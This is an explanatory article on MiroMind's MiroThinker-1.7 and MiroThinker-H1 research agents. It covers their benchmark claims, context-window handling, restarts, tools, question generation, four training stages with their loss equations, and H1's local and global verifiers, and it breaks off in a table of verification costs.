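# MiroThinker-1.7 and MiroThinker-H1: MiroMind's research agents of March 2026

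## What MiroMind released in March 2026

MiroThinker-1.7 and MiroThinker-H1 are research agents that the AI company MiroMind released in March 2026. A research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching the web, reading pages and running code over many steps. Anyone can download and run MiroThinker-1.7. MiroThinker-H1 is a closed system that MiroMind built on top of it. H1 adds verification by checking single steps as it works and the whole chain of evidence before it replies.

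MiroMind's main claim is that H1 does research better than the best models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had at the time (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The claim rests on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions used to score different systems. BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH test whether an agent can find obscure facts on the English and Chinese web, respectively, and FrontierScience tests expert scientific reasoning.

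A notice on MiroMind's *MiroThinker* GitHub page and the release post listed in its blog index (MiroMind, 2026) are both dated 11 March. MiroMind announced the release to the press on 16 March, according to the technology newspaper DIGITIMES (2026). A technical report came out alongside the announcement.

Some versions of MiroMind's claim are much broader than others. In its release post, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, MiroMind wrote that H1 was "outperforming every major model in the industry" on the two BrowseComp tests and "surpassing leading closed-source frontier models" on both parts of FrontierScience. The text of the post names no rival. Bai, Bing, Lei and colleagues (2026) are more specific in the technical report, which has the same title. They put H1 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, and ahead of Seed-2.0-Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, on BrowseComp-ZH.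 For science, they report only the Olympiad part of FrontierScience, where the rivals they name are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each a version behind the models in the headline.

The widest version of the claim covers all three American rivals on all three benchmarks. It appears in Davies Meyer's *MiroThinker H1* (2026), a marketing agency's summary of the 16 March announcement. The summary is a poor guide to MiroMind's exact words, since it lists GPT-5.6 Sol as the OpenAI model, and that model appeared only months later. Read literally, this version makes nine separate comparisons, each of which needs published scores for both models.

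### What a research agent does

A chatbot without tools would probably guess the answer to an invented question like this one: "A railway engineer from a Baltic port built a bridge that a flood swept away within ten years of its opening. The engineer's daughter later won a national prize for botany. What was the bridge called?" The chatbot has to answer from whatever it retained in training.

Each step a research agent takes consists of a thought, an action and an observation, in that order. The thought is a passage of text in which the model works out what to do next. In this case, the thought is that the daughter is an easier starting point than the bridge, because lists of prize winners are short. The action is a web search for women who won botany prizes, and the observation is the titles and snippets that the search engine returns.

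In the second step, the agent opens a page about the prize and finds two winners whose fathers were engineers. In the third, it searches for the first father and learns that he built ships. In the fourth, it searches for the second father, who built railways and came from the kind of town the question describes. In the fifth, it finds a list of this engineer's bridges with the years they opened and collapsed. In the sixth, it runs a few lines of code to compare the dates and finds one bridge that fits. The full record of these steps is called a trajectory. Bai and colleagues write it as a sequence of triples, (T₁, A₁, O₁), (T₂, A₂, O₂) and so on, for thought, action and observation. They also call a step a "turn" or a "round".

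Six steps is short compared with a typical BrowseComp question, which takes more than 200 tool calls according to MiroMind's model card for *MiroThinker*, the page that accompanies the downloadable files. In a search that long, a small mistake can do a lot of damage. If a careless web page had described the shipbuilder as a railway engineer, the agent might have spent its remaining steps researching the wrong family and named the wrong bridge, even though each step was sensible in itself.

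### Two open models and one closed system

The two downloadable models are MiroThinker-1.7-mini, with 30 billion parameters, and MiroThinker-1.7, with 235 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does with its input. Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few of the network's many parts run for any given token (a word or a piece of one). Mini uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, called its active parameters, so it needs roughly as much computation as a 3-billion-parameter model but as much memory as a 30-billion-parameter one. In the number format that MiroMind published, which takes two bytes per parameter, mini needs about 60 gigabytes, and the company's sample instructions spread it over four graphics processors. The larger model would take about 470 gigabytes in the same format.

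MiroMind does not say how many active parameters the larger model has. The number is probably similar to the 22 billion that VentureBeat reported for its predecessor of the same size, since both descend from Qwen3, the open model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. The two new models work only on text and can each take in about 256,000 tokens at once.

These models are open-weight, meaning that MiroMind published their parameters, in this case on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the models, including commercially, provided they pass on the licence and its notices. MiroMind also published the agent software, the evaluation scripts and the settings used for its reported scores, so outsiders with enough hardware can rerun the tests of 1.7 and check the results.

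MiroMind calls H1 a "proprietary agent" and has not released its weights. Bai and colleagues describe it as MiroThinker-1.7 with an added reasoning mode that contains the verifiers, and they give no separate parameter count.

The headline claim is about H1, the closed system, rather than MiroThinker-1.7, which is free to download. The two are easy to confuse. On a Chinese mirror of its GitHub page, MiroMind introduces "MiroThinker" as an agent that scored 88.2 on BrowseComp, which is H1's score, right below a line that gives 74.0 for MiroThinker-1.7. Davies Meyer went further and called the BrowseComp winner an open-source agent, although H1 is closed.

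### The company, and the versions before this one

Tianqiao Chen, the founder of Shanda Group, also founded MiroMind. In the release post, the company calls itself a Singapore-based maker of "intelligent prediction agents", but elsewhere on its website it lists Redwood City, California, as its headquarters and Singapore as a second hub for research and operations. MiroMind (2026) had launched its service to the public on phones and the web a week before the release.

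MiroMind's stated ambition is a "General Purpose Solver 300 Steps to 99% Certainty". If no mistake could be repaired later, completing all 300 steps correctly with 99% certainty would require each step to succeed with probability 0.99^(1/300), or about 0.99997. That is one mistake in roughly 30,000 steps. An agent that got 99% of its steps right would complete the whole chain correctly about 5% of the time. Real runs are more forgiving, since an agent can back out of a dead end, but the small margin for error suggests why a company with this goal would want to catch errors as well as avoid them.

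MiroMind released its first MiroThinker models in August 2025, and version 0.2, a month later, scored 17.2 on BrowseComp. Version 1.0, released in November 2025, introduced the idea of "interactive scaling". AI companies had mostly improved their models by making them larger or by letting them take in more text at once. MiroMind proposed training the agent to interact with its tools more often and at greater length, so that feedback from the web could correct its mistakes. Version 1.0 could make up to 600 tool calls on a single task, a number MiroMind advertised.

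MiroThinker 1.5 followed in January 2026, with an emphasis on financial prediction. MiroMind still described it as interacting more deeply and more often, but lowered the limit to 400 calls. The company now also promoted the model's efficiency, saying that the 30-billion-parameter version beat Kimi-K2-Thinking, a Chinese model about thirty times its size, on BrowseComp-ZH. VentureBeat reported the company's figure of as little as $0.07 per call, about a twentieth of Kimi-K2-Thinking's cost. Version 1.7 lowered the limit again, to 300.

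| Version | Date | Sizes (billion parameters) | Most tool calls per task | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker 1.0 | 13 November 2025 | 8, 30, 72 | 600 | 47.1 | 55.6 |
| MiroThinker 1.5 | 5 January 2026 | 30, 235 | 400 | 69.8 | 71.5 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 11 March 2026 | 30, 235 | 300 | 74.0 | 75.3 |

The larger gain in this table, from 1.0 to 1.5, coincided with a model more than three times as large, so the table doesn't prove that fewer steps give better answers. The comparison between 1.5 and 1.7 is cleaner because the sizes stayed the same, and the gain there is about four points on each test. We can also infer little from the limits about how many calls an agent actually made. In the tests of 1.7, the limit applied to a single attempt, and an agent that reached it without an answer could discard everything and start again, up to five times.

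MiroMind changed its stated aim in March. Its release post conceded that more turns, tool calls and retries "can deliver quick wins on benchmarks", but argued against relying on them. The company's reasoning was that a step that fails to advance the solution leaves noise that later steps build on, and on long problems the result is "not merely waste but debt". It said it would work on the quality of steps instead. To do this, it added a new stage of training in planning, reasoning and summarising for MiroThinker-1.7, and the verifiers for H1.

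### The benchmarks and how MiroMind scored them

BrowseComp is a test that Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. Its questions have short answers that are very hard to find but easy to check. The question about the bridge is of this type. Many pages might be relevant, but a reader can check a proposed bridge against the clues in a few minutes.

BrowseComp-ZH, which Peilin Zhou and colleagues published in the same year, does the same for the Chinese-language web. Both benchmarks measure persistence and skill in searching. An agent could do very well on them without having to weigh conflicting studies or write a readable report, so MiroMind is being generous when it says they measure "high-level research".

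FrontierScience is also from OpenAI. Its Olympiad part has short-answer problems in the style of international science competitions. Its Research part has open-ended tasks like those in a scientist's own work, and a grader has to judge the reasoning as well as the result. A high score on one part is weak evidence of how well a model will do on the other.

An agent that gets a question right today may get it wrong tomorrow. The model picks its words partly at random, and search results change from day to day. Bai and colleagues therefore ran tests several times and reported the mean, which they write as avg@k. If s₁ to s_k are the percentages of correct answers in k independent runs, then

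avg@k = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k) / k.

MiroMind used three runs for BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, and eight for FrontierScience-Olympiad. The notes to its results describe the scores as averages for "our MiroThinker-1.7 models", so it is slightly unclear whether H1 was run the same number of times.

Averaging several runs is stricter than taking the best result. For version 0.1, MiroMind reported both the best of three runs and the average of eight on a set of general assistant tasks. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 57.3 by the first method and 54.1 by the second, a gap larger than H1's lead over its nearest rival on BrowseComp.

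MiroMind used another language model to grade the agent's answers. This judge compares each reply with the reference answer and decides whether they match. A simple text comparison would mark many good answers wrong, because an agent replies in sentences and may give a bridge's local name where the answer key has the official one. For both BrowseComp tests, the judge was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. This method works best when the reference answer is a single name or date, as it is in those tests, because the judge needs no knowledge of the subject. Scientific answers can be harder to match, since two correct expressions may look quite different. Bai and colleagues do not name the model that graded FrontierScience.

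## How MiroThinker-1.7 works and how it was trained

The open model, MiroThinker-1.7, does the searching in both systems. It works without sub-agents, and a separate program (the agent software) carries messages between the model and its tools. Bai and colleagues based the model's loop of thought, action and observation on ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. The instructions in MiroMind's model card allow only one tool call per message, so the model receives each result before making the next call.

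### What stays in view

The model's context window holds about 256,000 tokens. Over 300 steps, that allows about 850 tokens per step for the thought, the tool call and the result, and one page of search results can use that many. The agent software therefore keeps every thought and action in the context but only the five latest results, and it cuts each of those to a maximum length.

Suppose the agent is about to take step t. In Bai and colleagues' notation, the earlier steps whose observations stay visible are

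S_t(K) = { i : 1 ≤ i ≤ t − 1 and i ≥ t − K }

where i is the number of an earlier step and K is how many observations to keep, which MiroMind set to 5. The software then treats each earlier observation O_i like this:

Φ_t(O_i) = Trunc_L(O_i) if i is in S_t(K), and ∅ otherwise

Trunc_L cuts a text to at most L tokens, and ∅ means that the observation disappears from view. Besides the question itself, the model sees

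C_t = { (T_i, A_i, Φ_t(O_i)) : i = 1, …, t − 1 }

With K = 5, the model's context at step 12 includes the observations with i ≥ 7, which are the results of steps 7 to 11. For steps 1 to 6, it includes only the model's thoughts and tool calls. At step 13, the result of step 7 drops out and the result of step 12 is added. The first deletion happens at step 7, when there are more than five earlier results for the first time.

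Under this rule, the model loses anything from older results that it did not write down. Suppose the agent opened a page at step 3 that named two prize winners, and the model's next thought mentioned only one. From step 9 onwards the other name is gone, and the agent would have to reopen the page to recover it. Bai and colleagues report "negligible performance degradation" from the rule, which they attribute to the agent's decisions depending mostly on recent results. MiroMind made a similar claim for version 1.0. Neither technical report gives scores with and without the rule. The claim is plausible for most searches, but it depends on the model taking good notes, which may be one reason MiroMind trains it to summarise.

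### When the agent runs out of steps

When the agent reaches its step limit without answering, MiroMind has it discard its context and start again from the original question, because that context may be full of thoughts about a false lead. The software also forces a restart if the agent keeps giving its answer in the wrong format. The limit is 300 steps for the two BrowseComp tests and the DeepSearchQA search benchmark, and 200 for the rest. The agent can restart five times, so it gets six attempts and at most 1,800 steps on one BrowseComp question. It has to answer on the last attempt, and if it still fails, the software returns the best answer it can find in the record of that attempt.

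Restarts can raise a score substantially. *REDSearcher* (Chu, Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent of the same size as MiroThinker-1.7-mini that wipes its history in a similar way, but does so when its context is nearly full instead of after a set number of steps. With this reset, its BrowseComp score rose from 42.1 to 57.4 and its BrowseComp-ZH score from 49.8 to 58.2. MiroMind gives no score for MiroThinker-1.7 without restarts, so we can't tell how much they contribute to its 74.0 on BrowseComp. Restarts also help only when the agent ends a run without an answer, so they can't correct a wrong answer that it gives confidently.

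The released code seems to work a little differently from the technical report. In *miromind 1.7*, an undated walkthrough of the code, the developer fatflowers found that after a failed attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong. The software adds this account to the question for the next attempt, so the agent does not start from the bare question after all. The default is three retries, while Bai and colleagues give five. It is unclear which version produced the published scores. The account of what went wrong could well help the next attempt, so anyone who reruns the tests should check this setting first.

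fatflowers also found that some steps do not count towards the limit. If the model repeats an earlier search word for word, refuses to go on or makes a call that fails, the software deletes the step and lets the model try again. It does this at most five times in a row, and it caps all attempted steps at 200 above the normal limit. A run of "300 steps" could therefore involve up to 500.

### The tools

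The search tool sends a query to Google through a commercial service and returns the title, URL and snippet of each result, with ten results by default. The model can narrow a search by country, language or date.

The page-reading tool takes a web address and a description of the information needed. It fetches the page, and a small language model returns only the relevant part. For version 1.5, MiroMind suggested Qwen3-14B or GPT-5-Nano as the small model and wrote that the choice made little difference. This saves a lot of space, but the main model never sees the page itself. If the small model omits a bridge from a list of those an engineer built, the extract won't show that one is missing.

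The code tools give the agent a temporary, isolated Linux computer on which it can run Python and shell commands and download files. By default, the computer shuts down after ten minutes. MiroMind admitted that version 1.0 used these tools badly. It sometimes tried to use the computer without starting it first, or wrote code to read a web page when the page-reading tool would have been far more efficient.

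The software around version 1.7 repairs some errors of this kind. When the model gets a tool's name or one of its settings slightly wrong, the software corrects the call and runs it. fatflowers found that the code catches a list of 21 names that models tend to invent for the temporary computer. The tools also block websites known to host benchmark answers.

### Making the training questions

Training a research agent requires many questions that are hard to research and have known answers. Writing them by hand is slow and expensive, so MiroMind has language models write them, using two methods.

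The corpus method starts from collections of documents that link to one another, such as Wikipedia and OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly papers. The software picks a document, follows its links to build a small network of related documents, and extracts facts that connect them. A language model then combines several facts into a question. In version 1.0, MiroMind first made the facts vaguer, so that "Paris" became "a European capital" and an exact date became a season in a particular decade. This method is fast and covers many subjects, but it doesn't guarantee hard questions. For example, a question meant to require four documents might be answerable from the first one alone.

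The second method, WebHop, gives MiroMind more control. It starts with the answer and builds a tree of facts beneath it, in which each link is a checkable relationship. The depth of the tree sets how many links a solver has to follow. To go beyond familiar sources, WebHop searches the live web for new facts and skips encyclopedias.

The question about the lost bridge shows how this works if we build it backwards. The people and the bridge are invented.

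```
Varn Bridge (the answer)
├─ the flood of 1893, seven years after the bridge opened
└─ Anton Rehm, railway engineer
   ├─ Liepāja, his birthplace
   └─ Elise Rehm, his daughter, who won a botany prize
```

The software now checks that the tree leads back to the answer. It gives a language model a table of facts about Rehm and the flood, with the bridge's name hidden, and asks it to identify the bridge. If Rehm had lost two bridges in the same flood, the software would reject the tree. The test is easier at the next level down, where a search agent given the facts about Liepāja and Elise has to narrow the engineer down to a few candidates but doesn't have to identify him for certain.

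The software then disguises names by replacing them with vaguer descriptions. "Elise Rehm" would lead straight to her father, so she becomes "a daughter who later won a national prize for botany", and Liepāja becomes "a Baltic port". If a language model can tell at once who a description refers to, the software replaces it. Finally, a language model turns the disguised tree into a question, using only the facts on its branches. The solver has to use the daughter to identify the engineer, then the engineer to identify the bridge.

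MiroMind then sorts the questions by having search agents of different strengths attempt them. The early stages of training use questions that weak agents can solve, and the later stages use questions that strong agents fail to solve.

An agent can fail because the question is faulty. The uniqueness test comes before the details are disguised, so the vaguer description may also fit a second engineer with a botanist daughter. A good agent could then find the other bridge and be marked wrong. When people checked 500 of Chu and colleagues' questions, just over 85% passed. For reinforcement learning, Chu and colleagues added an agent that checks each question against outside evidence, which cut the error rate to a tenth. Bai and colleagues do not describe a similar check on the finished question or give an error rate.

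Chu and colleagues also argue that a tree is the easiest shape a research question can have, as measured by treewidth, which reflects how many unknowns a solver has to consider together. They estimate the work as roughly N × d^(k+1), where N is the number of links to follow, d is the number of candidates at each link and k is the treewidth. A tree has k = 1 however deep it goes, so WebHop's trees can make a question longer but can't raise its treewidth. With ten candidates per link, each link in a tree takes about 10² = 100 checks. Their harder example asks for a 1990 gangster film whose director cast his own daughter as the main character's daughter. The film, the director and the actress each constrain the other two, so k = 2 and each link takes about 1,000 checks.

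This is a theoretical argument about worst cases, and an agent with a good search engine may never have to try every candidate. Still, it suggests that practice on WebHop questions may not prepare an agent equally well for every kind of search.

### Mid-training on single steps

MiroMind started with a version of Qwen3 that already had broad knowledge and could hold a conversation, then trained it in four stages to make MiroThinker-1.7. Version 1.0 had gone through the last three. The first stage is new, and is called agentic mid-training because it comes between a model's general training and its final training for a particular use.

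At this stage the model trains on single steps. In one type of exercise, it gets only a question and has to produce a plan and the first tool call. Another language model judges the output and rejects it for common mistakes, such as pasting the whole question into the search box, adding so many conditions to a search that it finds nothing, or guessing the answer before searching. If repeated attempts all fail, MiroMind drops the example.

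The other kind of exercise comes from the middle of a search. MiroMind takes a trajectory that reached the right answer, picks one step and rewrites it to improve it. The step might involve weighing the evidence so far, choosing the next tool or summarising partial findings. MiroMind then trains the model to produce the improved step given everything that came before it, sometimes in condensed form. Most steps in a successful search are not especially good, and this method avoids teaching the model to copy them.

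Both exercises have the same objective:

L_mid(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(y_k | C_<k) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, y_k is the text the model should produce at step k, and C_<k is everything before it. π_θ(y_k | C_<k) is the probability the model gives to that text, and E is the average over all examples. Training lowers L_mid by raising the probability of the good step. For example, if the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69. A real step has hundreds of tokens and a tiny probability, but the loss still falls as the probability rises. MiroMind also mixes in general material, because a model that trains only on planning and searching tends to get worse at other things.

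Mid-training most directly reflects MiroMind's new emphasis on the quality of steps. In the next three stages, the model learns from whole trajectories, and in the last two, trajectories are judged mainly by their final answers.

### Imitating whole searches

A model that can take a good single step may still not know how to string 200 of them together. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, it learns from complete "expert" trajectories. The experts are strong language models, and their work needs cleaning. Bai and colleagues found repeated passages, calls to tools that do not exist and searches in which the expert gave up after an error instead of trying again. They used a set of rules to clean up the data. The objective is

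L_SFT(θ) = −E[ Σ_t log π_θ(T_t, A_t | x, H_<t) ]

where x is the question, H_<t is the record of all steps before t, and the sum runs over every step in the trajectory. The model learns to predict the expert's thoughts T_t and actions A_t. It does not learn to predict the observations, which come from the recorded search and serve only as context. That makes sense, since the agent's job is to use search results and not to invent them.

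Imitation is limited because its training data contains only what the expert did, not what would have happened if the expert had done something else.

### Learning from pairs of attempts

In the third stage the model learns from its own successes and failures. MiroMind collects attempts from the model that came out of the second stage and pairs a trajectory with the right answer, H⁺, with one that got the same question wrong, H⁻. It then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023:

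L_DPO = −log σ( β [ (log π_θ(H⁺|x) − log π_θ(H⁻|x)) − (log π_ref(H⁺|x) − log π_ref(H⁻|x)) ] )

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The bracket measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the good trajectory relative to the bad one. At the start, the model and the copy are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the good trajectory by 6 and lowers that of the bad one by 4, the bracket becomes 10, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to −log σ(1), or about 0.31.

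DPO rewards only the gap in likelihood between the good and bad trajectories, so a model could widen the gap while making both less likely, as long as the bad one's likelihood fell faster. To guard against this, MiroMind adds the imitation loss from the second stage, applied only to the good trajectories. For MiroThinker-1.7-mini, it also adds guidance from an unnamed stronger model.

Bai and colleagues rank the attempts by correctness alone because they found that rules about plan length or the number of search steps introduced biases and did not carry over well between tasks. They filter the pairs first. A good trajectory needs coherent reasoning, an explicit plan and the right answer, while a bad one must at least reach an answer. Among the trajectories that pass, a lucky guess still ranks above a careful search that went wrong at the last step.

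### Reinforcement learning

In the final stage the model searches the live web, and its own results decide what it learns. The method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes the model attempt the same question several times and compares the attempts. Each attempt H gets a reward:

R(x, H) = α_c R_correct(H) − α_f R_format(H)

R_correct depends on whether a language model accepts the final answer as a match for the reference answer, and R_format is a penalty for breaking the required format. The two α values set how much each part counts. The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the average of its group of G attempts:

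Â_i = R(x, H_i) − (1/G) Σ_j R(x, H_j)

Imagine four attempts at the bridge question, with α_c = 1 and α_f = 0.2. (MiroMind does not publish its values.)

| Attempt | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right answer, correct format | 1.0 | +0.55 |
| 2 | Right answer, wrong format | 0.8 | +0.35 |
| 3 | Wrong answer, correct format | 0.0 | −0.45 |
| 4 | Wrong answer, correct format | 0.0 | −0.45 |

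The average reward is 0.45. Training makes the first two attempts more likely and the last two less likely, with the largest effect on the attempt that got everything right. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. This is why question difficulty matters so much at this stage.

Chu and colleagues also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives more weight to rare successes. They use 16 attempts per question. If only one succeeds, the division raises its advantage from about 0.94 to 3.9. If half succeed, it raises the advantage of each success only from 0.5 to 1. MiroMind's version omits the division, so it gives less weight to questions that the model almost never gets right. That may help if some of those questions are faulty.

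A weakness of this method is that it gives every step in an attempt the same credit or blame. Suppose the model usually begins with the bridge and only rarely with the daughter. In one attempt it begins with the daughter and searches well, but then misreads a date and gives the wrong answer. Training makes the whole attempt less likely, including the good opening. After a few such failures, the model might stop beginning with the daughter altogether, and then it could not learn that this approach was better. Researchers call this narrowing of choices entropy collapse.

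MiroMind's remedy is an extra penalty. The model is trained to maximise

E[ Â(x,H) log π_θ(H|x) − Σ_t β_KL(t,H) · D_KL( π_θ(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t) ) ]

The first part is the push from the advantages. In the second, D_KL measures how far the model's choices in situation s_t have moved from those of a frozen reference model, so this part holds the model back. The strength of the hold is

β_KL(t,H) = β₀ + β_ent · 1[ Â(x,H) < 0 and log π_θ(a_t|s_t) < τ ]

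where a_t is the token that the model chose, τ is a threshold, and the bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. All tokens get the basic penalty β₀. The extra penalty β_ent applies only to unlikely tokens in attempts that did worse than their group's average. If β₀ were 0.01 and β_ent were 0.05, the hold on these tokens would be six times as strong as on the rest. An unusual opening in a failed search would then keep some of its original probability, and the model could try it again. Bai and colleagues do not report a training run without the extra penalty, so its effect is unknown.

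Some searches take a few minutes and others far longer, so a system that trained on whichever attempts finished first would learn mostly from short, easy searches. Version 1.0 put unfinished attempts back in the queue for the next round. Version 1.7 gives slow attempts priority so that hard questions enter training as early as possible.

### How the recipe compares with others

Before MiroMind used mid-training for agents, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, and they say they were the first to do so for research agents. They argued that a general model that goes straight to the later training stages has to learn to be an agent and to copy expert demonstrations at the same time, and that these goals conflict. Their laboratory, part of Alibaba, used the method for Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter agent described in detail in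 the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (Tongyi DeepResearch Team, 2025). REDSearcher also uses mid-training.

| | MiroThinker-1.7 | Tongyi DeepResearch | REDSearcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3, exact version not given | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Mid-training material | Opening plans, rewritten single steps, summaries | Plans, reasoning, choices between actions, simulated tool use | Fact-finding and planning, then simulated tool use and whole searches |
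| Memory in a long search | All thoughts and actions, last five results | In one of two modes, a running report and the latest step | Full history, until a reset wipes it |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | Correctness, minus a format penalty | Correctness only | Correctness only |
| Protection against bad attempts | Extra penalty on unlikely tokens | Leaves some failed attempts out | Leaves out attempts with repetition, excessive length or many tool errors |

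The Tongyi DeepResearch Team had the same problem with failed attempts. It found that training on all of them could eventually make the model collapse, so it left some out, such as those that reached the length limit before producing an answer.

REDSearcher offers the best evidence on what mid-training contributes, because Chu and colleagues fine-tuned and tested the model after each part of mid-training. The average over four benchmarks rose from 42.8 without mid-training to 47.4 with all of it, and the BrowseComp score rose from 34.7 to 40.4. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, fell by one point. Agentic mid-training also improved agent performance by more than 6% in *Youtu-LLM* (2025), a report on a small language model. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) found gains with every agent program tested, though only for coding and with a single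 run per comparison.

These results make it likely that mid-training helped MiroThinker-1.7 as well, but they don't show how much. In REDSearcher's mid-training, the practice in fact-finding and planning most resembles MiroMind's, and it accounted for only 1.9 of the 4.6 points. The rest came from simulated tool use and whole searches, which MiroMind leaves to the next stage. The comparison is inexact because MiroMind's exercises do include steps from the middle of real searches. Bai and colleagues compare MiroThinker-1.7 with version 1.5, but they don't report a direct test, which would train version 1.7 with and without mid-training.

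### What MiroMind has not published

The technical report gives the equations for all four stages but few of the quantities. Bai and colleagues do not say how many questions, trajectories or tokens they used at any stage, or how much compute training took. They give no values for α_c, α_f, β, τ or the group size G. They do not name the models that wrote the questions and the expert trajectories, rewrote the single steps or judged the plans.

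Earlier versions give some clues about how 1.7 was trained. MiroMind said the models that generated trajectories for version 1.0 included GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3.1, from a Chinese company. Version 1.5 started from the "Thinking-2507" editions of Qwen3, and 1.7 may have too. With version 1.5, MiroMind also offered training software and MiroVerse, an open dataset of 147,000 samples, but Bai and colleagues do not say whether 1.7 used that data.

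Which expert models were used matters because a model that imitates another can pick up its abilities. If the experts were much stronger than Qwen3, part of MiroThinker-1.7's skill may come from them and not from MiroMind's training method. The amount and quality of the data may matter even more. The Tongyi DeepResearch Team concluded from its own experiments that success in reinforcement learning for agents depends more on good data and a stable environment than on the choice of algorithm. If that holds for MiroThinker-1.7 too, the equations matter less than the data and environment, and outsiders who can run the model still could not reproduce its training.

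## How MiroThinker-H1 checks its own work, and why that might help

To live up to its slogan, "300 Steps to 99% Certainty", MiroMind would need an extremely good checker, because even rare mistakes add up over 300 steps. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in a share e of its steps and a checker repairs a share c of those mistakes. The chance of a clean run of n steps is then

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 300, the formula gives these results:

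| Share of mistakes repaired | Chance of a clean run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 99% | 97% |
| 99.7% | 99% |

Reaching the slogan's 99% certainty would mean repairing about 99.7% of mistakes. A checker that repaired only 90% would still make a run with no unrepaired mistakes about fifteen times as likely, so checking could be very valuable even if 99% certainty is out of reach.

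### Why real searches depart from this arithmetic

The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that steps don't affect one another and that a single unrepaired mistake ruins the run. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses a similar model, in which the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. Under this model, an agent that completes half of all tasks of a certain length would reach 80% only on tasks about a third as long, and 99% only on tasks about a seventieth as long.

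Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates across many tasks can't establish this, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. For example, an agent that errs in 0.1% of steps on half of its questions and in 2% of steps on the other half would complete 300 steps without an error on about 37% of all questions. An agent with the same average error rate on every question would do so on about 4%. Nearly all of the first agent's successes would be on the easy half, so a checker could help most on the hard half.

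Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, followed this pattern, based on researchers' reading of the failed runs. In one run, the agent kept rewording its searches and paging through irrelevant results. The estimate is rough because whether a given step was wrong is partly a matter of opinion.

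But many mistakes do little harm. A pointless search wastes a step, and MiroThinker-1.7 can start again if it runs out of steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, concludes that real agents can do better or worse than the simple formula predicts. So 99.7% is a poor target for a checker. It matters more to catch mistakes that later steps would build on, and to catch a wrong answer before the user sees it. H1 has a separate verifier for each task.

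### The two verifiers

The technical report, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, explains each verifier in one short paragraph. The local verifier works during the search. Bai and colleagues argue that an ordinary agent follows the path to which its model assigns the highest probability, and that on hard problems this leads it to keep looking for confirmation of its first idea. Local verification prompts the agent to explore more thoroughly and to gather feedback from its environment at selected points. It can apply to a plan, a tool call or a change of hypothesis.

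In the search for the lost bridge, an inaccurate web page could lead the agent to research the shipbuilder instead of the railway engineer. Local verification might prompt it to look up the other prize winner's father first, or to find a second page about the shipbuilder. Either check would probably expose the mistake within a few steps.

Bai and colleagues describe two different abilities. Exploring more widely makes an agent more likely to come across the right answer, and checking a step reveals whether it was wrong. An agent could get better at exploring without getting better at recognising errors. MiroMind reports that the local verifier improved accuracy on hard questions and reduced the number of steps, but either ability could have contributed to those results.

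The global verifier checks the search as a whole. It organises the agent's evidence into a chain and checks whether the chain is sufficient. If it isn't, the system sends the agent back to fill the gap or try again. Within a limited compute budget, the system picks the candidate answer with the most complete and reliable evidence. According to MiroMind's release post, the best-supported answer should win, "not the most confident one". If the agent returned both the Varn Bridge and another bridge by the same engineer that stood for twelve years, the global verifier should reject the second, because the question says the bridge fell within ten years.

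Bai and colleagues give no algorithm for either verifier, no prompts, no account of how they trained a verifier and no rule for when to stop checking. They also don't say how often the local verifier runs or how many candidates the global verifier compares.

MiroMind also doesn't specify what information the global verifier is given. MiroThinker-1.7 is given only its five latest tool results, but the software logs all of them. A verifier with access to the log could compare the answer with the original tool results. If it were given only what the agent is given, it would mostly be checking the agent's own notes. Because of these gaps, the case for H1's design depends on a general argument about checking and on experiments with other agents whose methods are public.

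### Why checking can be easier than finding

Bai and colleagues base global verification on the idea that it is often easier to verify an answer than to produce one. Jason Wei, the first author of BrowseComp, makes this argument in the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His examples include sudoku, which can take many attempts to solve but is quick to check once completed, and BrowseComp itself.

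In the bridge question, an agent that doesn't know the answer has to search through many ports, engineers and prize winners, because each clue on its own fits too many of them. An agent that starts with the Varn Bridge only has to look up when it opened, when it fell, who built it and what the builder's daughter did. More clues add work to both finding and checking an answer, but more candidates add work only to finding it.

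In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) measured the difference by having three open-weight models both find answers and check them. The table gives the average number of tool calls for each task.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 / 18.0 | 48.3 / 9.0 | 17.4 / 10.6 |
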